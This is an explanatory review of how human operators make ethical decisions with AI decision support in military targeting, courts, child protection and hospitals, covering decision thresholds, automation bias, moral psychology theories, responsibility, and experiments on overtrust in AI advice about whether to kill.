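# How human operators make ethical decisions with AI assistance when the stakes are high

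## What operators decide and what makes the choice ethical

Decision support is software that gives a person information or advice and leaves the formal decision to that person. AI systems of this kind label figures on a screen, score people for risk or recommend a course of action. The operator, who makes or approves the decision, may be a soldier, a judge, a child-protection caseworker, a clinician or the pilot of a remote aircraft. These choices are ethical because a mistake can kill somebody, jail them or break up a family, and because even an operator with perfect information may have to trade one person's safety against another's.

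*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, reports that psychologists studied how people treat automated advice well before the current systems existed, mostly in aviation and healthcare. AI decision support is now also a full part of armed conflict, according to a March 2026 article on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A decision support system gives its output to a person, so a false identification harms nobody unless that person accepts it and acts on it (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*). The same system can sometimes work either way, depending on its setting. In the American Patriot air-defence missile system's manual mode, the crew decides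 whether to engage a target, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it without the crew's decision.

### The gunner's decision

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues gave Australian officer cadets this scenario in 2024. A gunner sits in a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint, with a camera, a screen and a remote control for the gun, and must cover with fire the colleagues who are scouting the area on foot. Both civilians and enemy fighters there carry weapons, so a weapon alone does not identify an enemy. The order allows the gunner to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. A stranger comes out of a cabin and approaches one of the colleagues, holding something. A text label on the screen classifies the figure or object. The label, which may be wrong, mimics the output of vision AI,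 software that detects, tracks and labels items in video.

The gunner has to decide whether this person is a fighter who is about to attack, which is a question of fact. The gunner also has to decide how much risk of killing a harmless person is acceptable to protect the patrol, which is a question of value that more observation can't answer.

Whether to shoot depends both on how likely an attack is and on how the gunner weighs the possible harms. Let p be the probability that the stranger is about to attack, L the harm that follows if the gunner holds fire and the attack comes, and K the harm of killing someone who meant none. If the death of a real attacker counts as no harm, which is already a value judgement, the expected harm is p × L from holding fire and (1 − p) × K from shooting. Shooting therefore does less expected harm only when p is greater than K / (K + L). That threshold is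 0.5 for a gunner who weighs the two harms equally, and 0.9 for one who thinks killing a harmless stranger is nine times as bad. A very good AI could supply p, but the video doesn't determine the ratio of K to L.

AI in such settings usually gives factual advice, which concerns what is the case, and often covers only part of the situation. The label "rifle" identifies an object but not the intent of the person holding it, and in a district full of armed civilians the order depends on intent. Moral advice, which concerns what ought to be done, is rarer, though a system that recommends a strike as worth the expected civilian deaths would be giving it. Factual advice can also contain a value judgement. Software displays "rifle" once its confidence passes a threshold, and the engineer who chose that threshold has already traded off false alarms against missed guns, perhaps without knowing what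 the gunner's mission would be.

### Rules, consequences and the law of war

The formula above is a small example of outcome-based reasoning, which judges a choice by its consequences, such as total lives lost. Duty-based reasoning judges a choice by rules, rights or roles. Many studies call the first utilitarian and the second deontological. The two often agree, but they disagree if the stranger is plainly a shepherd who has stumbled on the patrol and whose shout would bring enemy fighters. Someone who only counts lives might shoot the shepherd, while someone who believes civilians must never be targeted would not, even if more people would die as a result.

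Military ethics contains both deontological and consequentialist principles. Among the traditional criteria for going to war, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues class just cause, legitimate authority and right intention as deontological, while proportional response, last resort and a reasonable prospect of success concern consequences. The rules for conduct within a war are similarly mixed. Under the principle of distinction, as the ICRC summarises it, soldiers may directly target only fighters, civilians who are directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. If a person's status is in doubt, soldiers must by law presume that the person is a civilian. Applying the principle therefore depends heavily on establishing who or what the target is, and a label can help soldiers do this or mislead them.

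Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. Suppose the stranger really is an attacker but stands in front of a house with a family inside. *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) states that the rule forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule binds states in civil wars as well as in wars between states. *The principle of proportionality*, a guide from the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia, calls it one of the hardest rules in the law of war to apply, because it balances two quantities that have little to do with each other. A computer may estimate that three civilians will die, but it cannot determine from the same data whether three deaths would be excessive.

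Sources disagree about how much such estimates help. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) reports that commanders in some countries already use computerised casualty estimates as one source among several. It accepts that careful use of AI could reduce civilian harm, so long as a human still judges whether the attack is lawful. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) traces the habit of quantifying targets back to the Vietnam War and argues that overreliance on computed figures can displace the contextual judgement proportionality requires and make civilian harm seem normal. Both positions leave the value judgement to the commander, but they differ over whether commanders will keep making it when they are given a computed figure.

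### Forms of assistance

Blanchard and Bruun divide decision support into describing, predicting and recommending, and one system may do any or all of these. The system's output takes several forms, which leave the operator more or less to decide.

An AI system that only labels what it detects leaves the operator the most to decide. A gunner who reads "rifle" still has to judge intent, look for bystanders and decide whether to fire. A risk score also does some of the prediction, for instance by rating how closely a man's recorded movements match those of known fighters, and the operator has to decide what score is high enough to act on. With a ranked list, the operator chooses how far down to go and how carefully to check each entry. Operators tend to overlook people who aren't on the list, and Blanchard and Bruun note that a system for prioritising targets influences which ones its user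 sees.

A system that recommends an act, such as which target to strike or which munition to use, leaves the operator to accept, change or refuse it. A restricted menu goes further because it determines which options the operator has. The cadets who played the gunner could click to shoot or let the clip run out, but they could not shout a warning, fire into the ground or radio the colleague on the screen. The researchers set these limits for good experimental reasons, but the designer of a working interface can limit an operator in the same way by choosing which buttons to include.

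An operator may exercise far less judgement than the form of assistance allows. Blanchard and Bruun warn of the "passive approver", and the ICRC of a "human rubber stamp" who launches an attack based solely on the system's output. Either can happen even when the system has a modest label, if the operator has five seconds to respond.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, who describe people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the operator acts on a wrong prompt, as when a gunner has a fair view of a camera but fires because the label reads "rifle". In an omission error, the operator fails to act because no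 prompt comes, as when a man with a gun walks up to the patrol and the gunner waits for a label that never appears. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes the same errors among clinicians, who may follow wrong AI advice that contradicts the clinical information they hold, or miss something because the AI did not raise it.

Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. A single case of overreliance does not prove bias. For example, an AI's labels might be right 95 times in 100, while a gunner in bad light is right 80 times in 100. If rifles and cameras are equally common and the two sources err independently, then when the AI labels an object a rifle and the gunner sees a camera, the label is right about 83 per cent of the time. It is therefore sensible for the gunner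 to believe the label, even though it will sometimes be wrong. The gunner would be biased if they believed it just as firmly in full daylight, when their own eyesight is more reliable.

The same example shows why an operator needs more than good factual advice to decide. A gunner who needs to be 90 per cent sure of an attack before shooting should hold fire here, even while thinking the label is probably correct.

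### The same structure in courts, child protection and hospitals

At a bail hearing, a risk score addresses the factual question of how likely the defendant is to miss court or commit a crime if released. The judge must still make a value judgement about how large a risk justifies jailing someone who has not been convicted. A caseworker who screens reports of child abuse may see a score for the likelihood of later harm, and must decide what likelihood warrants an investigation that will frighten a family that may have done nothing wrong. In triage, software can estimate which patients will deteriorate without treatment, but staff must still decide whether the last bed should go to the sickest patient or to the one with the best chance of surviving.

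People select which facts an AI system reports. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that AI systems turn need into a predicted cost and risk into a probability, and that someone with their own values had to choose those proxies. A hospital that ranks patients by expected cost of care has decided what counts as need before any doctor looks at the list.

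### What makes a decision far-reaching

The ethical choices at issue here are serious and hard to repair, first because nobody can undo them. Ji borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's idea of a big decision: one that transforms a life, is irrevocable and closes off alternatives that continue to shadow it. Ullmann-Margalit had in mind people choosing their own futures, but an operator's decision usually changes someone else's life. Ji complains that research on human oversight attends to the professional making the decision and neglects the person it affects.

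The number of people a decision affects also matters. The gunner decides about one stranger, but a commander working down a machine-made list decides about many, and a cut-off on a bail score affects every defendant who comes before the court. Faster decisions increase that number. Blanchard and Bruun point out that they allow more attacks in quick succession, before better information about a target arrives.

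Operators also often get feedback late or not at all. A remote pilot may never find out who was in a building they struck. A judge who detains a defendant cannot learn what that person would have done if released, but if a released defendant commits a violent crime, the newspapers may report it. A caseworker who closes a file hears about it again only if harm comes to light. Operators therefore have little chance to learn how well the AI performs, or how well they perform without it.

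### The conditions of responsibility

Philosophers usually hold a person responsible for an act, and so open to praise or blame for it, only if the person had enough knowledge and enough control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) breaks this knowledge into awareness of what one is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences and, on some accounts, the alternatives. A gunner who shoots a photographer because the label read "rifle" knows that she is shooting a person but not that the person is harmless.

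Whether her ignorance excuses her depends on why she didn't know. If she had skipped the briefing on how often the labels fail, most philosophers would say her ignorance was partly her own fault and excuses her less. They disagree about what makes it her fault. On a strict view, she is to blame only if she knew, when she skipped the briefing, that doing so was wrong. Critics reply that this excuses too many careless people, since forgetting or not bothering to think would become a defence. The dispute matters for operators because they rarely understand the systems they use. The same encyclopedia's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives the example of American judges who used risk scores in sentencing without fully understanding how the software calculated them, partly because the method was a trade secret.

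Control requires that the person acted freely and that the act helped cause the outcome. The gunner's click plainly helps cause it, and the engineers who trained the software and the officer who ordered it put on the gun contribute less directly. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The standard case in computing is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and investigators found it hard to blame any one person.

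The law is more settled. The ICRC insists that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for the use of force, and rules requiring human oversight of AI rest on a similar assumption. How responsible operators feel is a separate question. Some may use the machine to lessen their guilt, which theorists call moral buffering. Long dependence on it might also weaken operators' skill at ethical judgement, which theorists call moral deskilling.

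### Kinds of evidence

Theories of automation and moral judgement predict how operators will behave, but some are loose enough to fit opposite results. In laboratory experiments, researchers can make a label right or wrong and see what changes. However, no lives are at stake, and the gunner's clips lasted about 20 seconds, while a real watch can last hours. Records from courts and child-protection agencies cover real decisions with real consequences, but they lack some outcomes, such as what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Trials that randomly assign AI assistance within an institution give a cleaner comparison, though they generally record what professionals decided and seldom why.

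Researchers can use surveys and wargames to study officers and officials whom they could never place in danger, but these methods record what people say they would do, which may differ from what they do. Case reports on accidents and strikes come closest to the decisions that matter most. However, they are few, often depend on secret records or anonymous witnesses, and cannot show how the same crew would have acted without the machine. Tests of remedies, such as training or a redesigned screen, address the most practical question, but a short session cannot show whether any improvement lasts through months of routine use.

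## Theories of how operators reason and what they predict

Researchers need a standard of good judgement to tell whether an AI system has improved an operator's. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, offers one. Psychologists have theories about how people actually settle moral conflicts, and engineers and philosophers disagree about how a machine affects the person who uses it.

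### A benchmark for good judgement

The gunner's threshold can serve as the benchmark for any strike. Let V be the harm that a correct strike prevents, C the cost of a wrongful one, and p the probability that the target is hostile. If holding fire counts as zero, striking is worth p × V − (1 − p) × C on average, so the operator should strike only if

p > C / (C + V).

An accuracy figure for the AI helps estimate only p, while C and V remain ethical judgements. An operator who reasons from duties might set C so high that the threshold approaches 1, or might refuse to do the calculation because they believe a civilian's life should not be weighed.

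If an operator's C is nine times V, the threshold is again 0.9. Suppose the operator identifies targets correctly 72 per cent of the time and the AI 80 per cent, their errors are independent, and hostile and civilian targets are equally common. The chance that both classify a target as hostile is 0.72 × 0.80 = 0.576 if it is hostile and 0.28 × 0.20 = 0.056 if it is civilian. When both do so, p is 0.576 / (0.576 + 0.056), or about 0.91, which is above the threshold, so the operator should strike. The same method works for the other combinations of classifications.

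| Operator's view | AI's label | p | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enemy | enemy | 0.91 | strike | strike |
| civilian | enemy | 0.61 | hold | strike |
| enemy | civilian | 0.39 | hold | hold |
| civilian | civilian | 0.09 | hold | hold |

If the AI were right only 50 per cent of the time, its label would give the operator no information, so p would stay at the operator's own 0.72 or 0.28. An operator who deferred to it anyway would be showing automation bias.

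An operator with a threshold of 0.5 should follow the 80 per cent AI every time, even when it contradicts what they see, but an operator with a threshold of 0.9 would be making a serious mistake by doing so. Researchers therefore can't tell good judgement from bias by counting how often operators follow the AI unless they also know what the operators value.

Better information can also lead a perfectly rational operator to kill more civilians. Alone, the operator with the 0.9 threshold is never more than 72 per cent sure that a target is hostile, and so never strikes. With the AI, that operator strikes whenever both judge the target hostile. Among 1,000 targets, half of them hostile, this produces 288 correct strikes and 28 wrongful ones. By the benchmark, this is a small gain, because each wrongful strike weighs nine times as much as a correct one, so the 28 wrongful strikes cancel out 252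 of the correct ones.

The 0.91 also depends on whether the operator and the AI make the same errors and on how many targets are hostile. If bad light makes the operator wrong every time the AI is, p falls to about 0.78 when both classify the target as an enemy. If the errors are independent but only one target in five is hostile, p falls to 0.72. In either case, the operator should hold fire.

### Intuition against calculation

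The benchmark sets out what an operator should do, given certain values. The best-known theory of what people actually do is the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process model. It grew out of two imaginary cases where a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one worker. In the footbridge case, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. Both acts kill one person to save five, but people endorse the switch more often than the push. On Greene's account, as *Moral judgment as information processing* summarises it, quick emotional responses drive duty-based judgements, while controlled reasoning supports outcome-based ones. On this account, the thought of pushing a man to his death provokes a much stronger emotional response than the thought of pulling a lever.

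A gunner who kills with a mouse click from 500 metres away is more like someone pulling the lever in the trolley problem than someone pushing a person off the bridge, so the model suggests that remote weapons make outcome-based choices easier. It also suggests that haste makes these choices harder, because reasoning takes time. Operators of remote weapons are often both distant and rushed, and the model doesn't predict which effect is larger.

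Critics have challenged several parts of the model. *On the Wrong Track* separates two of its claims: that duty-based judgements come from automatic processing, and that outcome-based judgements come from controlled processing. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. Experiments that ask people for an immediate answer and then a considered one cast doubt on the second claim. *CAN Algorithm* describes one such finding, that participants already leaned towards the outcome-based option intuitively.

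Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, make a more basic objection. Researchers infer the reasoning from the choice, so anyone who sacrifices one to save five counts as an outcome-based reasoner. That inference works only if people have no third way of deciding, each of the two ways always leads to its own option, and nobody makes mistakes. A gunner who shoots might have weighed the outcomes, panicked or misread the screen, and the recorded choice would be the same. They also object that the theory is adjusted to fit results that seem to contradict it. For example, six patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex accepted pushing the man more often than healthy people did. Critics read this as a refutation, because the damage seemed to affect a region that the theory linked to outcome-based reasoning. Greene replied that the damage had removed the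 emotional alarm.

### Consequences, norms and the preference for doing nothing

Someone who refuses to push the man may be obeying a rule against killing, may care little about the five workers, or may dislike intervening in anything. The trolley cases can't separate these motives. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews a method that can, the CNI (consequences, norms, inaction) model.

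Researchers give each participant four versions of the same dilemma. In one set, the participant directs a hospital in a developing country where a foreign student has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, the participant decides whether to give her a drug that will stop the spread but kill her, which a norm against killing forbids. In the other two, the participant decides whether to send her home for treatment, which a norm of saving life requires. Sending her home will save her but may spread the virus. Each pair has one version where the virus kills children and old people and one where it only causes stomach cramps, so that acting does more good than harm in one and more harm than good in the other.

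The model then describes each answer as the result of a short series of steps. With probability C (here sensitivity to consequences, not the cost of a wrongful strike), the person chooses the option with the better overall result. If consequences don't settle the answer, the person follows the norm with probability N. If neither settles it, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. The last column gives the results for someone with C = 0.3, N = 0.5 and I = 0.6.

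| Norm | Benefits of acting | Probability of acting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| forbids | exceed costs | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.44 |
| forbids | fall short | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.14 |
| requires | exceed costs | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.79 |
| requires | fall short | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.49 |

Researchers observe the four probabilities and work backwards. Subtracting the second row from the first, for instance, leaves C.

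The separation changes some familiar conclusions. Gawronski and Ng pooled the CNI studies and found that people with psychopathic traits were much less sensitive to norms (a correlation of −0.45) and, if anything, slightly less sensitive to consequences (−0.15). Their tendency to choose the outcome-based option more often in trolley studies therefore seems to reflect less concern for norms rather than unusual concern for the greater good. The pooled data also fit poorly with Greene's model, which predicts that reflection strengthens sensitivity to consequences and leaves sensitivity to norms unchanged. Reflection was associated with slightly more of both (0.08 for consequences and 0.12 for norms). In two experiments with 194 American online workers each, a distracting mental task left both sensitivities unchanged and made people more inclined to do nothing.

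If gunners shoot more often when the screen carries labels, they may be thinking harder about the patrol's safety, caring less about the rule that protects civilians, or simply losing their reluctance to act. Researchers can't tell which from a count of shots. The wording of the question also matters. People asked what they would do were less sensitive to norms and more inclined towards inaction than people asked what was acceptable, so researchers who survey officers' opinions may misjudge how the officers would act.

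The review covers 67 studies with 16,532 participants, but only one of its samples, a group of 190 Americans, consisted of military cadets. Gawronski and Ng stress that the model describes patterns of answers, not the thinking behind them. Quinlan and Cohen object that it still doesn't account for error, so it will classify a person who tries to maximise lives saved but miscounts as someone who did not care about consequences.

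### Compromise and taboo

All these dilemmas force a choice between two options, whereas a commander can often strike a smaller target or accept a somewhat higher risk. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, let people choose a point in between. In 2016 they asked 1,745 American adults, recruited online, how a country that was certain to win a war should end it. In one version, conventional fighting would kill 6 million soldiers. Bombing that killed 4 million civilians would end the war at once, and lighter bombing would save about six soldiers for every four civilians killed. Each participant judged 21 versions with different numbers, then judged the same 21 again after the researchers changed who had supported the war or volunteered for it.

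Seventy-one per cent of participants chose a compromise at least once, although Greene and a colleague had proposed that the prohibition on harming innocents is non-negotiable, which should leave people at one extreme or the other. Guzmán and colleagues explain the compromises with a three-part mental system. One part combines the conflicting values into a scale of rightness, another works out which options are available, and the last picks the available option that ranks highest. The person experiences only the result, as a feeling that this option is the most right.

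The researchers fitted a formula to the average answers. With its parameters rounded, the formula gives the rightness of an outcome as √(w × civilians spared) + √((1 − w) × soldiers saved), where w is the weight on civilians. When neither group had wanted the war, w was 0.61, and the formula's best solution to the version above spared about 2.0 million civilians and saved about 2.9 million soldiers. When the soldiers had volunteered, w rose to 0.80, and the best solution spared about 2.9 million civilians and saved about 1.6 million soldiers.

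Participants were also very consistent. The researchers counted contradictions, in which someone's choices implied both that one outcome was better than another and that it was not. In the version where neither side was willing, 71 per cent of participants never contradicted themselves, while simulated people who answered at random typically contradicted themselves 61 times. Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the weighing must be unconscious, because nobody could hold so many comparisons in mind. Consistency alone doesn't establish this, because a person who always spared half of each group would also avoid contradictions, apart from those caused by rounding, and anyone can follow that rule deliberately. But that rule can't explain why participants on average saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them.

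Greene answered that the dual-process model does not deny compromise. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) responded that no version of the model explains compromises as consistent as these. The compromises seem robust, since Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) found in *Robots in the moral loop* that when 62 American cadets answered a simplified version of the task, 61 per cent of first choices were compromises. It is less clear whether people weigh lives this smoothly under fire, with minutes or seconds to decide.

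The psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on taboo trade-offs suggests that many people treat some values as sacred and find it offensive even to consider exchanging them for ordinary goods such as money. People will discuss the tragic choice between soldiers' lives and civilians' lives, but they prefer not to state a trade-off between a civilian's life and the price of a more precise bomb. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* (2025) observes that people generally avoid active trade-offs once they see a decision as moral, because their self-image as moral people is at stake, and that experimenters therefore often spell out the trade-off for them. Operators may dislike putting a number on C for the same reason, but if the software already contains one, they can act on it without stating it.

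### Recognition under pressure

Experts in a hurry may not weigh options at all. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 American firefighters, with 23 years of experience on average, about how they had commanded crews at unusual fires. Across 156 decision points, the researchers found signs of the commander comparing two or more options in fewer than 12 per cent. In over 80 per cent, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and did what was typical for it. The researchers called this a recognition-primed decision.

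Mattingsdal (2026), in *Assessing Military Professionals' Endorsement of Decision-Making Assumptions*, describes the steps an expert follows. The expert notices cues, forms expectations about what will happen next and identifies a plausible goal, and a course of action comes to mind. They then imagine carrying it out. If they see that it would fail, they adjust it or, if they cannot fix it, move on to the next most typical response. They do not estimate a probability and compare it with a threshold at any step.

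The firefighters' accounts came from memory, and the researchers often had to infer which alternatives had existed. The study did not measure whether commanders who recognised a situation chose better than those who compared options. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (2026) reports considerable continuing controversy over the nature of expert decision-making. Not all soldiers think of good decisions in Klein's terms. Mattingsdal surveyed 225 Norwegian military personnel in 2024 and 2025 and found that their beliefs fell loosely into two groups, one about planning and one about evidence and logic, though these groups explained only 29 per cent of the variation in their answers.

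For an operator with decision support, the system's label becomes one of the cues for recognizing a situation. The word "rifle" may make the operator think of an ambush, and start imagining how to respond to one, before they have looked at the person's hands. Firefighters quickly see whether the fire goes out, but an operator who rarely learns who was in the building has much less chance to learn reliable patterns, though they may feel just as sure of them.

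### What a machine might do to the operator

Some theories concern what changes when a machine stands between a person and the harm. The engineer Mary Cummings argued in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that an interface can create a moral buffer, a psychological distance that lets people separate themselves ethically from their own actions. She thought the danger was greater when users see the system as a legitimate authority. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues add that an operator may follow the AI partly to avoid guilt if things go wrong.

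Moral buffering resembles part of an older and broader theory, the psychologist Albert Bandura's account of moral disengagement. Most people hold back from cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it. Bandura described ways people avoid this self-condemnation, such as passing responsibility to an authority, spreading it through a group, using sanitised words or seeing the victim as less than human. A strike system could make several of these easier, since it gives the operator a recommendation to defer to and shows a symbol on a map in place of a person. *Why Prioritize Personal Gain Over Principles?* (2026) linked a calculating frame of mind to moral disengagement in two questionnaire studies and an experiment, but the temptations were money, status and improper help, which are very different from a decision to kill. In a review, *Bad machines corrupt good morals*, Köbis, Bonnefon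 and Rahwan (2021) concluded that AI systems which only advise may corrupt people no more than human advisers do. They were more worried about systems that act as partners or delegates, which let people profit from wrongdoing and still feel good about themselves. On that view, a system that only labels objects should corrupt operators less than one that carries out the task for them.

Moral deskilling is the loss, over years, of the ability to make ethical decisions. The philosopher Shannon Vallor warns that it may happen to people who hand those decisions to machines. Dobos and colleagues set out the argument, which goes back to Aristotle, that ethical judgement is a skill and that people get worse at it without practice. A person has to notice what matters in a situation, weigh it, reach a verdict and act on it. Soldiers who lost this skill would be helpless when the system gave no guidance,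 and their judgement might also be worse in civilian life. How far the argument applies depends on which of these steps the machine takes over. A gunner who receives only the label "rifle" still has to practise most of them. The closest tests so far concern clinicians' technical skills, which may not decay in the same way as ethical judgement.

In *The impact of intelligent decision-support systems on humans' ethical decision-making*, Poszler and Lange (2024) reviewed 45 publications. The authors they reviewed expected individuals to deliberate better and act more in line with their own values, but expected society to suffer deskilling, slower moral progress and gaps in responsibility. Poszler and Lange propose that the effects depend largely on whether a system guides users through their own deliberation or gives them an answer.

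### Who answers for the harm

The responsibility gap was first a claim about who deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers and users of machines that learn cannot fully predict what those machines will do, and so cannot fairly be held responsible for all of it. In 2007 Robert Sparrow argued that if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, it might be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander and pointless to blame the machine. Decision support seems to close the gap because a person makes the decision, except when that person has five seconds and no way to check the label, and so lacks much of the knowledge and control that responsibility requires. Dobos and colleagues report a related psychological worry, that soldiers who can blame their equipment take less care.

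The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish expects that when a complex system fails, the human nearest to the failure will absorb the blame, even if they had little control, while the technology and its makers escape it. She calls this the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that buckles in a crash to protect the people inside. Research on car crashes partly supports her. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) reports that people blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash, but that when a car and its driver both fail to avoid a pedestrian, they typically blame the driver most. Nobody yet knows why the pattern reverses, or whether it holds outside driving.

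Elish and Sparrow can both be right, since Elish describes who gets the blame and Sparrow describes who deserves it. An operator who expects to be the crumple zone has a reason to protect themselves, and will follow the AI if the institution punishes people for overruling it, or ignore the AI if the institution punishes them for trusting it.

### The optimists' case

Optimists about AI assistance point to how badly people do without it. In 1994, two American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two American helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* treats this as one of many cases in which people misread an uncertain target under time pressure and killed civilians or friendly forces. Software that recognised the helicopters might have stopped the pilots. Dobos and colleagues describe further hopes that AI could help soldiers tell fighters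 from civilians, keep decisions lawful at the speed of modern combat, and prevent the shortages of support that make misconduct by troops more likely.

The benchmark supports this case. An operator with a threshold of 0.5 will strike 28 per cent of the civilians they see when relying on their own eyes, and 20 per cent with the AI's help. The gain depends on the AI being more accurate than the operator in the conditions of the mission, and on the operator keeping the same threshold as before. Because the gain is in the rate of error, an AI that cuts that rate by a quarter but doubles the number of targets operators can process will still leave more civilians dead.

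### Where the predictions differ

Experimenters can test reliance by varying the AI's accuracy. Operators who reason as the benchmark requires will give more weight to a good system than to a poor one, and no weight to a useless one. Operators with automation bias will defer even to the useless one. Dobos and colleagues add that operators may instead trust what they see themselves and disregard the AI, a possibility that both optimists and pessimists overlook. In that case, the AI's labels will make little difference, whether they are good or bad.

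The psychological theories predict different effects of time pressure. On Greene's model, it reduces outcome-based choices. If Guzmán and colleagues are right that moral weighing is quick and unconscious, time pressure should matter little. Klein's account implies that time pressure impairs novices more than veterans, so findings from students might not apply to professionals. His account also implies that an AI's label will influence operators more if it appears before they have sized up the scene than if it appears a few seconds later.

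For moral buffering to hold, operators with an AI must both report less felt responsibility (how responsible they say they feel for the decision or its result) and become more willing to cause harm. If they feel less responsible but choose as before, the AI has made them feel better without making their decisions worse. The moral crumple zone concerns observers, so its test is whether outsiders still blame an operator who had little real control.

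To test moral deskilling, researchers would have to take the system away from operators who have used it for months and compare their decisions with those of a similar group who never had it, which can't be done in a single session. To test the optimists' claim, they would have to count all wrongful strikes, including any that happened only because the AI made more strikes possible.

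## Experiments in which an AI says who is a threat

An operator who reasons as the benchmark requires will ignore an AI that is right only half the time. Two research groups have given people an AI this inaccurate in simulated decisions to kill. In one experiment, American students and online volunteers changed their minds in most cases where the AI contradicted them. In the other, Australian officer cadets made much the same decisions whatever labels the AI gave.

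### A robot that disagreed at random

The American result comes from a drone-warfare game in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Four were marked with a tick, meaning enemy fighters, and four with a tilde, meaning civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered and rated their confidence again. The robot commented on this second answer, and participants then either fired a missile or withdrew.

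The robot did not process the images. It agreed with the participant in half the rounds and disagreed in the other half, regardless of who was right. At the start it told participants that it could analyse such images but could also make mistakes, and that the decisions were theirs. Participants did not learn during the game whether any identification was correct. To make the stakes vivid, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also told participants that letting enemies go would get civilians killed, so a pacifist could not avoid harm by refusing to fire.

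In Experiment 1, 135 students played alongside either a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it. They kept 98.8 per cent of their identifications when the robot agreed, but reversed 58.3 per cent when it disagreed. In 61.9 per cent of the rounds in which it disagreed, their decision to fire or withdraw went against their first identification. Across all the disagreements, their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. The physical robot influenced them no more than the projection did.

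The students still showed some discernment. If they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, their final accuracy would have been 0.721 × 0.417 + 0.279 × 0.583, or about 46 per cent. Their actual final accuracy, which was higher, implies that they reversed roughly 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones, assuming that their initial accuracy was the same whether or not the robot went on to disagree.

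Experiment 2 moved the game online, with 423 American adults whose average age was 42. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 67.3 per cent of their identifications, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. Reversing answers at random at the same rate would have left accuracy at about 45 per cent, so the averages show no discernment. In the researchers' regression, however, participants in both experiments were less likely to reverse a correct answer. These two results are hard to reconcile for Experiment 2, and the evidence for discernment comes mainly from the students.

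In Experiment 1, people who switched their answer when the robot disagreed had started out less confident than those who kept theirs, with an average of 49 compared with 66. After switching, they averaged 48, so they had adopted the robot's answer without becoming surer of it. When the robot agreed, confidence rose by 16 points, even though its agreement was as random as its disagreement.

Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent also reversed their decisions more often. In Experiment 2, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.85. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people followed the robot at least partly because they thought it was competent, rather than just to conform. But participants gave these ratings after the game, so some may have rated the robot highly because they had followed it.

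Given those beliefs, deferring was defensible. The only clue that the robot was useless was how often it disagreed with the student. A student who was right 72 per cent of the time should expect a 90 per cent accurate robot to disagree in about four rounds out of 12, and this one disagreed in six. Two extra disagreements are weak evidence. A student who felt they were guessing would expect six disagreements from any robot, however accurate. The participants did show automation bias, but they had almost no way to tell that the robot was useless.

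Participants who had first seen civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who had first seen enemies. Holbrook and colleagues attribute this to a reluctance to kill, even in a simulation, and suggest that real operators might resist bad advice to harm more than bad advice to hold back. A preference for doing nothing would produce the same pattern, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

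### Labels on a film clip

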